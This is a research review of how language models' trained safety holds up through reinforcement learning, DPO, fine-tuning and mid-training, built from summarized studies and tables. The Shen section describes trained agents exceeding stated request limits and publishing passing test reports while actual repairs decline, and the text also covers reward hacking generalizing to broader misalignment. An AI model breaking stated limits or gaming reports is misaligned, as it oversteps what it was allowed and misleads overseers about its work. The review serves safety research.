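Only the math base model became safer, and it was not very safe to begin with. A second run from the same model, with a different algorithm, reduced its harmful answers to 38.0%. All three Instruct models, which had learned to refuse, gave more harmful answers after reinforcement learning. Two of those increases are small enough that they could be due to chance. The third, from 9.9% to 15.7%, is about four times its standard error, and a second classifier, which scores the severity of harm, also gave that model a worse score.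 On the four smaller datasets, the same model's rate of harmful answers barely changed.

The contrast with imitation is real, but the two methods improved the model's abilities by very different amounts. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 0.6 points, while imitation raised it by 10 or more. A stage that hardly changes a model's abilities can be expected to leave its refusals mostly unchanged too. The 7-billion-parameter base model is better evidence for persistence, because it gained 13.6 points on MATH-500 while its harmful answers rose by only 2.1. But it was a base model, so it provides little evidence about learned refusals.

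### A computer-use agent that kept most of its safety

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested an agent with much more safety to lose. Their model, SCOPE, operates a desktop computer from screenshots, using the mouse and keyboard. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and fine-tuned it on 2,740 recorded examples of three kinds at once:

- 2,199 show an ordinary task done correctly.
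- 460 show the agent avoiding a hazard, such as a fake login page, and still finishing the task.
- 81 show it refusing, because the goal is harmful or no safe way to reach it exists.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on 961 newly generated tasks and rewarded only task completion. The model's safety therefore carried over from the first stage, which had trained safety and capability together.

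| Training | Tasks completed (OSWorld) | Attacks avoided (OS-BLIND) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.80% | 5.00% |
| Supervised, capability examples only | 49.03% | 6.70% |
| Supervised, all examples | 49.72% | 66.30% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 54.17% | 64.30% |

The agent's task completion rose by 4.45 points and its attack avoidance fell by 2 points, so it kept about 97% of the safety gain. A reference-model penalty can't explain this, because the published objective for this stage doesn't include one, only a clip that discourages large updates.

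The survival of the agent's measured safety is more striking because most of it depended on just 3% of the examples. When Kang and colleagues left out these 81 refusals, supervised training produced an agent that avoided only 13.0% of attacks.

OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided whenever the agent doesn't complete the harmful action, whether it spotted the danger, refused outright or simply failed at the task. Accidental failure can't account for much of the 64%, because agents with no safety examples completed the harmful action more than 90% of the time. Fewer accidental failures could account for the 2-point drop, though, since a more capable agent also fails less often at harmful tasks. Kang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the current length of training, and a longer run might weaken safety further.

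### Tasks where breaking a rule pays

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that deliberately reward unsafe behavior, which none of the experiments above did. In one, an agent has a set of computing jobs to finish and may send a limited number of requests to an outside service. The instructions state the limit, but the tools don't enforce it. An agent that exceeds the limit finishes more jobs and earns more reward.

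Every task meets two conditions. The agent can complete it without breaking a rule, and at least one way of breaking a rule earns more than the best rule-abiding strategy. If $V$ is the reward for a whole attempt, then

$$\max_{\text{compliant}} V\;<\;\max_{\text{violating}} V.$$

Shen calls a violation profitable if it earns more reward than any compliant attempt could. In the request task, the reward accurately measures the work the agent did, but it doesn't depend on whether the agent had permission.

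Shen trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on task reward alone and once with a penalty of 1 for any attempt that broke a rule. The results below come from 48 attempts per condition. Work is scored from 0 to 1.

| Request task | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a rule profitably | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
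| Finished with no violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under the strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a looser limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Training with task reward alone nearly tripled the rate of violations. The last row shows that the agent also did much better after training when the limit was looser and it could do well without violations. A developer who evaluated only the quality of its work would see a clear improvement and could miss the increase in violations.

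In another task, the agent has to repair software and publish a passing test report, and the reward depends on the report. Training brought the reported score close to its maximum while actual repair decreased. Violations also appeared on some tasks where Shen had recorded none before training.

Reducing the share of tasks with bad incentives helped only temporarily. Shen trained agents on mixtures in which either 25% or 100% of the tasks made violations profitable. After the same amount of training, the rate of profitable violations on the request task was 18.8% with the 25% mixture and 81.3% with the 100% mixture. But when training on the 25% mixture continued to 128 updates, the rate reached 97.9%. An early check might therefore have underestimated the harm from occasional flawed tasks.

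The penalty works if it exceeds the advantage of breaking the rule:

$$\lambda>V^*_{\text{violating}}-V^*_{\text{compliant}},$$

where each $V^*$ is the best reward of its kind. In one pair of request tasks, the penalized agent completed 0.708 of the work with the 9 requests it was allowed, and all of it with 17 requests once the limit was loosened. If those were the best possible results, any penalty above 0.292 would make it worth staying within the limit. One weakness of this penalty is that a single violation already incurs all of it, so an agent that breaks a rule by accident gains nothing by complying afterwards.

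Joint training, which applies the penalty from the start, left no profitable violations on the request task. Shen also continued training an agent with the penalty after it had already learned the shortcuts from task reward. That agent committed fewer profitable violations than one that continued on task reward alone, but the penalty didn't eliminate them. This suggests that including the constraint from the beginning works better than adding it after the reward stage, though the two experiments didn't use matched training runs.

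Shen's experiment doesn't directly test a safety stage followed by a reward stage. The starting model had general post-training but no specific training on these rules, and it already broke them in over a quarter of attempts. Shen also selected the tasks so that violations would be rewarded. The experiment therefore shows how strongly a bad incentive can change behavior, but not how common such incentives are in real training data.

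### Does the incentive explain the difference?

A natural explanation for the difference between these results is that safety from earlier training survives when breaking the constraint earns no extra reward and erodes when it does. In Cho and colleagues' theorem, this corresponds to a covariance between safety and reward that is near zero for math problems and strongly negative for Shen's tasks.

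SCOPE fits this account. The tasks in its reinforcement learning stage contained no planted hazards, so the agent had no obvious way to earn reward by falling for one. Plaut's DPO experiment also fits, since helpfulness and safety scores were almost uncorrelated in its training data and most of the safety gain remained. The best support comes from Shen's two mixtures, which differed in how often violations earned reward but used the same amount of training. Drift was faster in the mixture where violations earned reward more often.

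Reward exploitation is a weaker explanation for the results from Cho and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, which gave more harmful answers after math training that never rewarded them. It can't explain the damage from imitation, which has no reward to exploit. The s1.1 model went from 9.9% harmful answers to 50.3% after it was trained to copy worked solutions. So a bad incentive can cause severe drift, but removing it doesn't guarantee that safety will hold. Training can also weaken refusals as a side effect of changing the weights they depend on.

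An incentive can also affect behavior outside the tasks that provide it. Shen cites Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking*, as evidence that reward hacking (earning reward in ways the developer didn't intend) can generalize to broader misalignment. Shen's own evidence is limited but consistent with this. An agent trained only on the software repair task exploited flaws in 68% of attempts on 25 unfamiliar game tasks, compared with 32% for the starting model. Shen chose those tasks as illustrations, so the percentages don't estimate a general rate.

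A developer who wants to rely on the condition has to know whether it holds, which is hard to establish because an automatic check can pass answers that it shouldn't. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models that were supposed to work out a rule but often just listed the label of each example. It also proves, in a simplified model of training, that even a complete record of the training run gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the check accepted, so someone has to audit a sample of answers independently. The same paper cites evidence that reinforcement learning can amplify hacks a model picked up in earlier fine-tuning, so a behavior too rare to notice before this stage may be common after it.

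Anthropic appears to treat incentives as part of the problem in its own models. In an assessment after cybersecurity incidents, it says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behavior, and is also expanding its alignment training. It adds that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

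### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Most of the rise in Olmo 3 Instruct's unsafe answers on AILuminate came during DPO, before reinforcement learning began. Latif and colleagues also tested a Think version, which reasons at length before answering. The table separates DPO from reinforcement learning for both versions and gives the share of final answers judged unsafe.

| After this stage | Instruct, AILuminate | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench |
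|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.8% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| DPO | 8.9% | 5.3% | 18.2% | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 9.8% | 3.9% | 15.3% | 7.6% |

DPO made both versions less safe on both sets of requests. Reinforcement learning then lowered the unsafe rate in three of the four columns. In the fourth, it added about 11 unsafe answers out of 1,200, which could easily be chance. Results were similar with SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is much stricter. It rated the Think model as complying with 34.9% of harmful requests after fine-tuning, 46.3% after DPO and 34.6% after reinforcement learning.

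These figures offer some reassurance about the last stage, but Latif and colleagues' warning against drawing causal conclusions still applies. Instruct and Think also differ in data and objectives, so the higher rates for Think don't prove that learning to reason made the model less safe.

The Allen Institute also released five models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning or DPO in between. These models had no trained refusals to lose, but their unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench varied widely. The rate was 10.3% for the model trained on following instructions, 20.2% for a mixture of tasks, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for math and 55.7% for general tasks. The base model's rate was 39.0%, but it received its requests in a different format, so comparisons with it are rough. The differences among the five trained models are stronger evidence, and they suggest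 that the choice of tasks may matter as much as the decision to use reinforcement learning.

### Lost or suppressed?

If a reward stage only suppresses safety, a light repair might be enough, but if it erases safety, developers have to teach it again. Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that safety is suppressed. They worked mainly with models that had learned to reason by imitating long worked solutions, including several that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

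The simplest evidence that the models could still refuse involves no training. Adding safety reminders or demonstrations to the prompt led the models to give fewer harmful answers. One of these methods reduced the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 29% to 1% in two different models. But the same additions lowered the models' scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, by 11 points.

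That trade-off led Li and colleagues to suspect that reasoning was crowding out safety. To test the idea, they scored each weight by its size times the strength of the signal passing through it:

$$\text{score}=|W|\cdot\lVert X\rVert_2.$$

They computed the scores once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples. Then they removed the weights that ranked in the top 40% for reasoning but outside the top 30% for safety. Harmful answers fell sharply, whereas removing a random 20% of weights made no difference.

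This test has three weaknesses. The safety examples came from AdvBench, which was also one of the two test sets. Li and colleagues chose the cutoffs using results on the other test set, JailbreakBench. A model with its reasoning weights removed may also be worse at writing a usable harmful answer, and a failed attempt would count as safe.

Their repair method, SafeReAct, trains small LoRA adapters on every fifth layer so that the full model's internal activations on harmful prompts resemble those of the pruned model. A second loss term keeps its activations on reasoning problems close to their original values. The training takes 300 steps on a single GPU and needs no examples of safe answers. Across four reasoning models, the rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench fell from between 23% and 45% to at most 1%, while MATH-500 scores dropped by 1 or 2 points. The models still answered nearly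 all of a set of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. SafeReAct also reduced a medical model's rate of harmful answers from 66% to 6%, while the model's score on a medical exam fell by 3 points.

SafeReAct works impressively well, but it doesn't settle whether the safety it restores was already in the models. It trains on harmful prompts and pairs the pruned model with a reminder not to produce harmful content, so some of the refusals could be new. Li and colleagues note that the distilled R1 models didn't start from safety-trained models, which leaves it unclear what safety the reasoning could have suppressed. OpenThinker-7B is better evidence, because it started from a Qwen model that had learned to refuse. Its harmful answers fell from 43% to 0%. None of the four main models learned to reason directly through reinforcement learning, so the claim that a reward stage suppresses safety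 is still an extrapolation.

Latif and colleagues have evidence that doesn't depend on retraining, because Qwen3 models can answer with or without visible reasoning using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes they tested. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, for instance, it rose from 31.7% to 40.8%. In the largest model, the rise from 18.3% to 20.0% could be chance. Some refusals evidently remain in the weights but depend on how the model answers.

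They also tried their own repair method on VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned heavily for reasoning. At each step, the method makes 30 randomly altered copies of the model, scores their answers, and shifts the weights toward the copies that did best, while an anchor pulls the weights back toward their starting values. With only 30 training prompts, it reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, about the same rate as the Qwen model VibeThinker was built from. The model solved one fewer of 200 math problems after the repair. Without the anchor, the unsafe rate fell only to 13.8%. This was a single training run, and the same AI judge supplied both the training scores and the main test results.

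If repairing a model's safety takes little effort, getting safety right before the reward stage matters less, but only if the repair is the last step. If the developer then resumes training on tasks, the model again enters reinforcement learning with refusals it learned earlier. Neither team put a repaired model through another round of reinforcement learning. Anthropic acknowledges that, in its work on automated researchers that fix alignment failures, it also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

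## Safety training before and throughout the pipeline

Developers can start teaching a model about safety before post-training by putting safety data into pretraining, into mid-training (the stage just after pretraining), or into every stage. "Safety first" is therefore a matter of degree. If a model learns about safety throughout training, the schedule is joint, even though safety training began as early as possible.

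### Four schedules for one pretraining run

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied when they introduced safety data. They used three treatments from earlier work. The first rewrites harmful passages to keep the facts but explain the danger. The second turns the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. The third scatters a special marker through harmful text, so the model learns to predict the marker when text is harmful.

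The treatments began at the start of pretraining for one model, after 20% of the tokens for another, and after 60% for a third. Until the treatments began, the models trained only on text rated safe. A fourth model, labeled 100%, trained only on safe text throughout and never received the treatments, so it tests filtering rather than a very late start.

Every model then went through the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, and one pass of fine-tuning on grade-school math. After each stage, Sam and colleagues measured attack success, the share of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response. They compared ordinary sampling with SafeBeam, a search that keeps ten candidate continuations and drops those most likely to lead to the harm marker. SafeBeam works like a robot's safety critic, except that the same weights produce both its predictions and the answers.

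| Test | Best start, ordinary sampling | Best start, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful prompts, after instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| Harmful prompts, after math fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Harmful prompts with optimized attack text | Little difference | 20% or 60% |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | 0% or 20%, slightly | Later starts, slightly |

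Under ordinary sampling, models usually did best when they trained on safe general text first, then on general and safety data together. But after the math fine-tuning, starting safety data at 60% was no longer among the best options, which suggests that safety lasts longer if safety training begins fairly early. SafeBeam probably gains more from an early start because it needs accurate predictions of the marker, which improve with more training.

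Capability tests by Sam and colleagues don't support their suggestion that safety data may interfere with learning basic language if it arrives too soon. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when safety data started at 0% of training, 36.7% at 20%, and 35.6% at 60%. The filtered model averaged 36.1%.

### An earlier start usually means more safety data

All the treated models kept receiving safety data until pretraining ended, so in every comparison the models that started earlier also got more of it. The model that started at 0% of pretraining trained on 600 billion tokens of the treated mixture, the one that started at 20% trained on 480 billion, and the one that started at 60% trained on 240 billion. The filtered model got none.

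Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more treated text didn't consistently make a model safer. That rules out the simplest explanation, that more is always better, but too much treated text could still make a model less safe. If 400 billion tokens were the ideal amount regardless of when the model saw them, the starts at 20% and 60% would beat the other two, as they did for the base models under ordinary sampling. A cleaner test would give two models the same 240 billion tokens of treated text, one in the first 40% of pretraining and the other in the last 40%.

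Such a test would also show whether safety persists through a long stretch of training without safety data. This experiment can't show that, because every treated model received safety data until pretraining ended. The error bars cover only the variation from repeatedly sampling answers, not the variation between pretraining runs.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes closer to holding the amount constant. It compares models trained on the same 500-million-token mix of synthetic text about AI behavior. One model received the mix during mid-training, the last 9% of base-model training, and the other received it in a short extra run that made up the final 1%. The later insertion changed the base model's behavior more, whether the text described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Spreading such data throughout pretraining had a smaller effect than either insertion.

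This is good evidence that safety data can have a large immediate effect even if it isn't introduced early. It is weaker evidence about how long the effect lasts, because the results are for base models that had just been trained on the data. The shorter run also concentrated the same data into fewer steps, which may have strengthened its effect.

### Teaching safety and reasoning together in mid-training

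*Safety Mid-Training* describes a joint stage between pretraining and post-training. The method starts with about 185,000 prompts, 23% of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model writes a short document with the same seven headings, including relevant knowledge, possible consequences and the best way to respond, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. A larger model filters the results.

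The same headings work for both a math problem and a request for help stealing passwords. For the math problem, the best response is a solution strategy. For the password request, the consequences include a loss of privacy, and the best response is to redirect the user to legitimate account recovery. The idea is that a model can learn to judge dangerous requests with the same habits it uses to solve ordinary problems.

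In one experiment, the researchers varied the share of unsafe prompts while keeping the total amount of data fixed. Attack success stayed high with no unsafe prompts. With only unsafe prompts, it fell to zero, but the model refused many harmless requests and did worse on general tasks. A share of 25% gave the best balance. This result supports mixing the two kinds of data but doesn't show when to mix them.

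Mid-training on about 200 million tokens reduced the attack success rate by 72% to 81% in three Qwen3 base models. The rate fell from 30.4% to 8.4% in the 1.7B model, from 34.1% to 6.6% in the 4B model, and from 25.4% to 4.9% in the 8B model.

Those reductions somewhat overstate the method's benefit. The base models had not been instruction-tuned, while the mid-training data included prompts and answers in chat format. The smallest model's average on general benchmarks also rose from 29.8% to 58.6%, so part of the reductions probably came from learning to respond to requests at all.

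### What remained after general training

The comparisons after fine-tuning are more informative. The researchers fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples, of which either half or none were safety examples. They also tested two older kinds of safety data, one from the project that supplied Sam and colleagues' treatments and one from *Alignment Pretraining*. The table shows attack success.

| Safety data before fine-tuning | 1.7B: half safety | 1.7B: none | 4B: half safety | 4B: none | 8B: half safety | 8B: none |
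|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 26.3% | 10.8% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Safety pretraining data | 12.4% | 37.1% | 7.7% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| Alignment pretraining data | 12.3% | 28.0% | 7.3% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| Safety mid-training | 8.9% | 11.2% | 5.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

Mid-trained models kept most of their safety when fine-tuned without safety examples. Attack success rose by only 2.8 points for the smallest model, 1.0 for the middle one and 0.2 for the largest, compared with just after mid-training.

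Starting safety training early wasn't enough by itself. After general-only fine-tuning, models that had trained on either of the older datasets were less safe than models with no earlier safety data. Those datasets, at about 2.7 billion and 1.3 billion tokens, were much larger than the mid-training data, so the advantage of mid-training didn't come from using more text. The comparison is imperfect because the models also learned from different fine-tuning responses.

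The general fine-tuning was a weak test of whether the safety from mid-training lasts, though, because its worked reasoning followed the same pattern as the mid-training data, including attention to consequences. This reasoning made even the untreated models safer. In the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, attack success fell from 34.1% to 13.6% with no safety examples. Ordinary task data without this pattern might remove more of the safety that mid-training adds.

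Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter models on 5,000 prompts, either a mixture of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone. Leaving out the safety prompts lowered final safety by 13.2 points in the model without mid-training and by 1.4 points in the mid-trained one. The larger gap reflects a missed chance to learn safety rather than forgetting, since the model without mid-training had little safety training to forget. The smaller gap shows that the mid-trained model had less need for safety rewards.

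These tests show that the effects of some kinds of early safety training last, but they don't show that the same training works better early than late, because after general-only fine-tuning the mid-trained model had seen tens of thousands of unsafe prompts and the untreated model had seen none.

The paper's comparison of fine-tuning and mid-training, mentioned earlier, does hold the amount of data constant, since both use the same data. Attack success in the 4-billion-parameter model was 22.8% after fine-tuning and 7.5% after mid-training. But the timing is also constant, because both runs start from the same base model and each is the only further training it receives. The two runs differ in procedure. Mid-training trains on the prompts as well as the responses, whereas fine-tuning usually trains only on the responses, and other settings may differ too.

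The 22.8% is also a weak result for fine-tuning. In the table, the same base model reached 10.8% after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples it had generated, half of them about safety. To test timing, the researchers would have to train one model on the safety data before general training and another after it.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) gives less reason to expect the effects of early training to last. In its experiments, mid-training could improve a model under favorable conditions, but small amounts of conflicting data later could override what the model had learned. The effects also carried over inconsistently to behaviors the training couldn't demonstrate directly. Most of the experiments used one fairly simple setting and few repeated runs, but the result fits the pattern from reinforcement learning, where safety held up much better when later training didn't reward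 unsafe behavior.

### Four published training orders

Developers of large models rarely publish tests of different training orders, but some publish the order they chose. DeepSeek (2025) describes the training of its reasoning model R1, and Upstage's *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) does the same for a 102-billion-parameter Korean and English model. *CoSMo-RL* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers a model that reasons about images and text, and SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a 688-billion-parameter model.

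| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | Next | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning and other tasks | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | The same, plus helpfulness and safety |
| Solar Open | Many tasks, including safety | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool use | DPO on preferences and safety, plus some reasoning |
| CoSMo-R1 | Worked reasoning | Reinforcement learning on general ability | Reinforcement learning on safety, values and general ability |
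| A.X K2 | Many tasks, including safety | Reinforcement learning on instructions, preferences and tool use | The same, plus safety |

All four recipes end by training safety alongside other abilities, rather than finishing safety before starting on reward or leaving it for a separate final stage. Two of them also teach safety during supervised fine-tuning, so their models have already learned some safety when reinforcement learning begins.

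### The developers' reasons

R1's final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and the helpfulness and safety rewards applied only in the last 400. Those rewards came from learned scoring models, and DeepSeek found that training on such scores for longer could lead to reward hacking. Amazon's team gave much the same reason for putting RLHF last. That is a good reason to keep this training short, but a short period could also come earlier. The argument for putting it last depends on whether later reasoning training would undo it, which DeepSeek didn't report testing.

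R1's training involved more steps than the table shows. DeepSeek first trained another copy of the base model with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that the later fine-tuning started again from the base model. The earlier copy supplied about 600,000 reasoning examples but none of its weights, so any loss of safety in that copy could reach the final model only through those examples. Restarting this way lets a developer keep the reasoning a model learned through reinforcement learning without keeping all of the training's other effects.

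DeepSeek's reference-model penalty gives earlier behavior only limited protection, because the current model replaces the reference every 400 steps, even within a stage.

DeepSeek published benchmark scores for each stage of R1's development. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1% for the fine-tuned model to 87.6% for the finished one. The score on AIME 2024, a test of competition math, also rose slightly, from 78.1% to 79.8%. But the stage-by-stage results include no safety test. DeepSeek rates the finished model's safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and reports better results when a separate risk-control system checks its output. Those final scores can't show whether reasoning training weakened safety along the way.

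Upstage trained Solar Open for reasoning first, then for preferences and safety. In the reasoning phase, the training algorithm needed no reference-model penalty, which saved memory but removed one limit on how much the refusals learned during fine-tuning could change. The final phase covered the same 38 risk categories as the fine-tuning data. To protect reasoning, Upstage relied on DPO's reference-model penalty and mixed in some earlier reasoning data.

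This is a sensible way to limit the safety tax, and Solar Open finished with strong math scores. But Upstage reports no results for any other order, and its main benchmark tables include no safety tests. It describes training on reasoning first and preferences second as one possible pattern and says other ways of dividing the training deserve study.

Ding and colleagues give the most direct argument for adding safety late. They warn that training on complex tasks after safety training can cause "safety forgetting", so they build general ability first, then train safety, values and general ability together. They also argue that a model with stronger reasoning is better at recognizing danger.

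For the paper's main model, built from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average safety score rose from 63.4% to 85.2% and the average score on reasoning tests rose from 61.2% to 68.9%. However, its score on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The paper describes this as no significant drop, although its discussion section acknowledges tension between safety and instruction following.

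The paper also says its experiments confirm the need for staged training, but the relevant experiment tests something else, whether to train on images and text at the same time or on one and then the other. The table shows results on MSSBench, which contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe situations.

| Training | Safe situations handled correctly | Unsafe situations handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
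| Images, then text | 98.2% | 23.3% |
| Text, then images | 96.0% | 32.0% |
| Both together | 86.5% | 55.3% |

Joint training on images and text made the model much better at recognizing danger, but it also led to more mistakes in safe situations. The experiment did not vary when safety training began. If anything, the results favor mixing over separate stages, but only for different kinds of input.

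When SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on one ability per stage of reinforcement learning, the model learned to exploit the reward for that ability and got worse at behaviors the stage left out. The developers therefore trained it on several abilities in every stage. Between stages, they looked for the model's weakest behaviors and changed the data to address them.

That experience supports joint training, but it also suggests that SK Telecom's own schedule put safety at risk by leaving it out of the early stages of reinforcement learning. The model had seen safety examples during fine-tuning, but they made up only about 0.9% of roughly nine million examples, and the reinforcement learning used no reference-model penalty. SK Telecom reports no experiment that includes safety from the first stage, and its main evaluation has no safety category.

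SK Telecom could run such a test without pretraining a new model. Pretraining A.X K2 took about 70 days on 512 GPUs, whereas all its reinforcement learning used only about 100,000 prompts. The company could start two runs from the same fine-tuned model with the same safety prompts, spreading the prompts across every stage in one run and using them only in the later stages in the other. Measuring safety after each stage would show whether the delay did any harm.
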